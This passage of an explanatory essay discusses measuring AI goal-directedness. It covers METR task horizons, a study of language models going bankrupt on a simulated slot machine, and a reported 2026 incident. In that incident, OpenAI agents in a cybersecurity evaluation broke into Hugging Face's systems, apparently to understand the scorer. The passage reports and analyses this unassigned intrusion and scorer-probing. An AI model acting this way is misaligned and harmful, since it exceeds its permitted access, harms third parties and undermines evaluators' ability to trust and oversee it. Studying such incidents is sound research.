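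Some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is inevitable, since a model has less time to fail on shorter tasks. If the model failed at a constant rate per hour, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The actual 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that some fairly short tasks are difficult for reasons other than length. The 50% horizon is also uncertain, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

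The choice of success rate could change how models rank. A hypothetical model that completes 8-hour tasks half the time and 4-hour tasks 80% of the time would rank below Mythos Preview at 50% and above it at 80%. A researcher who can check every result and retry might prefer Mythos Preview, while someone who needs a task done properly the first time might prefer the other model. The 50% and 80% figures also mix ability with effort, so neither measures goal-directedness.

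### Language models at the slot machine

In some experiments, language models keep doing something that makes them worse off. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each started with $100 and could stop at any time. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake when it won, so the models could expect to lose an average of 10% of each bet, and the best choice was not to play. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. The researchers tested each betting rule with 32 versions of the prompt, and each model played 1,600 games under each rule.

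| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bet | Bankrupt, free choice of bet | Rounds per game, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | 27.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% | 7.7 |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, because a player with $100 who bets $10 a time can't go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds, and the models usually stopped before that. So Lee and colleagues ran a further experiment with LLaMA and much larger bets. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when the rules set every bet at $70, 5% when it chose one bet at the start and had to keep to it, and 85% when it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round, although its average bet was then less than half of $70. After its first loss, it usually stopped if its bet was fixed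 but always continued if it could choose a new one.

The bankruptcy rate also doesn't distinguish between different ways of losing. LLaMA played 28 rounds on average, while Gemini played four. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large bet at the start, which can't have been an attempt to win back losses. A limit on the first bet would have prevented those bankruptcies, but would probably have helped LLaMA much less.

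A second game offered a choice between a safe exit and three gambles with the same average loss but different levels of risk. Asking the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while asking them to maximise their reward had no clear effect. The models also raised their targets during play. Counting only targets they stated outright, this happened in 25 to 37% of games with the target prompt and hardly ever without it.

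Obedience could explain part of this. Someone who starts with $100, aims for $200 and stops only on reaching it or losing everything will go bankrupt at least half the time in a losing game, whatever bets they choose. A model could therefore go bankrupt just by pursuing the target it was given. But obedience doesn't explain why some models set a higher target after reaching the first.

### Miscalculation, imitation or addiction

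One explanation for the bankruptcies is that the models couldn't work out the odds. The bankruptcy rate was about 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning than when it had the same number of added instructions but left these out. In a much stronger test, the models were told that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When they could choose their bets, up to $70, the bankruptcy rate then fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to 0% for Gemma, but only from 82% to 47% for LLaMA.

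So poor calculation, or a failure to act on the calculation, may explain most of the behaviour of Gemini and Gemma but not of LLaMA. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations, because the instruction included both the result of the calculation and the best action. The models may also have understood the task differently from the researchers. The prompt began by saying that the model was playing a slot machine at a casino. People who play slot machines usually expect to pay for the entertainment, so playing wouldn't be irrational for a model that took playing to be its task.

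Another explanation is that the models imitate gamblers. Lee and colleagues added an example game to the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or raised the stakes. The example clearly mattered in only one of six comparisons with three commercial models. In that comparison, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the example of raising the stakes. However, a mistake in the examples' arithmetic made raising the stakes look more profitable than it was.

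Lee and colleagues conclude that imitation explains little, but their experiment tested only whether models copy an example in the prompt. The models may still be reproducing stories about gamblers from their training text, including the language of winning back losses, which became more common in five of the six models when they could choose their bets. Researchers could test this by replacing the slot machine with a choice that has the same odds but no such stories attached, such as one between crop varieties. The second game partly did this by describing investments instead of a casino, and the models still took harmful risks, but people also write about chasing losses on investments.

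The experiment gives little reason to think that the models have a mechanism like addiction. The main theories of human addiction all describe a change in the person, but LLaMA's weights didn't change during the experiment, and each game started afresh. In the study, "addiction-like" describes only the pattern of behaviour and isn't a claim that the models feel craving or withdrawal.

The researchers found a component of LLaMA's and Gemma's internal activity that affects their bets. They took the difference between the models' activity in rounds with unusually bold bets and in rounds with unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to the activity during play raised the bets, and removing it lowered them. But any system that sometimes bets high and sometimes low must differ internally on those occasions, so being able to raise or lower the bets this way is not yet evidence of anything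 like craving.

Their result also adds to the doubts about probes. A different pattern of activity predicted how aggressively a model would bet, but adding it had no effect on the bets. As in the maze experiment, activity that predicts a model's behaviour need not cause it.

### An aim that nobody assigned

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main aim, which nobody had assigned them, seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

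The agents' behaviour was persistent and apparently well coordinated, but it didn't keep to the task. They would look strongly goal-directed if measured by the effort they put into understanding the scorer, but much less so if measured by how well they kept to their assignment, and a single score would have to combine the two somehow. They also differ from the gambling models, whose losses can come from erratic choices as well as from a steady aim.

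The incident is hard to describe as a "hot mess", since random errors would not make hundreds of agents work towards the same end. It doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who made a claim about the proportions of different errors across many runs and warned about badly specified goals. But it shows that a low share of consistent errors on test questions would be poor grounds for ruling out that agents consistently pursue an unwanted aim elsewhere.

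It also isn't clear whether the agents wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake or only to get a higher score. It is hard to separate means from ends by observing behaviour, which is also a limitation of MEG. Changing the situation could help, as it did with the rats. Researchers could repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment and tell the agents beforehand exactly how the scorer works. If the agents no longer tried to break in, that would support METR's account of their motive, but if they still tried, they must have wanted something more.
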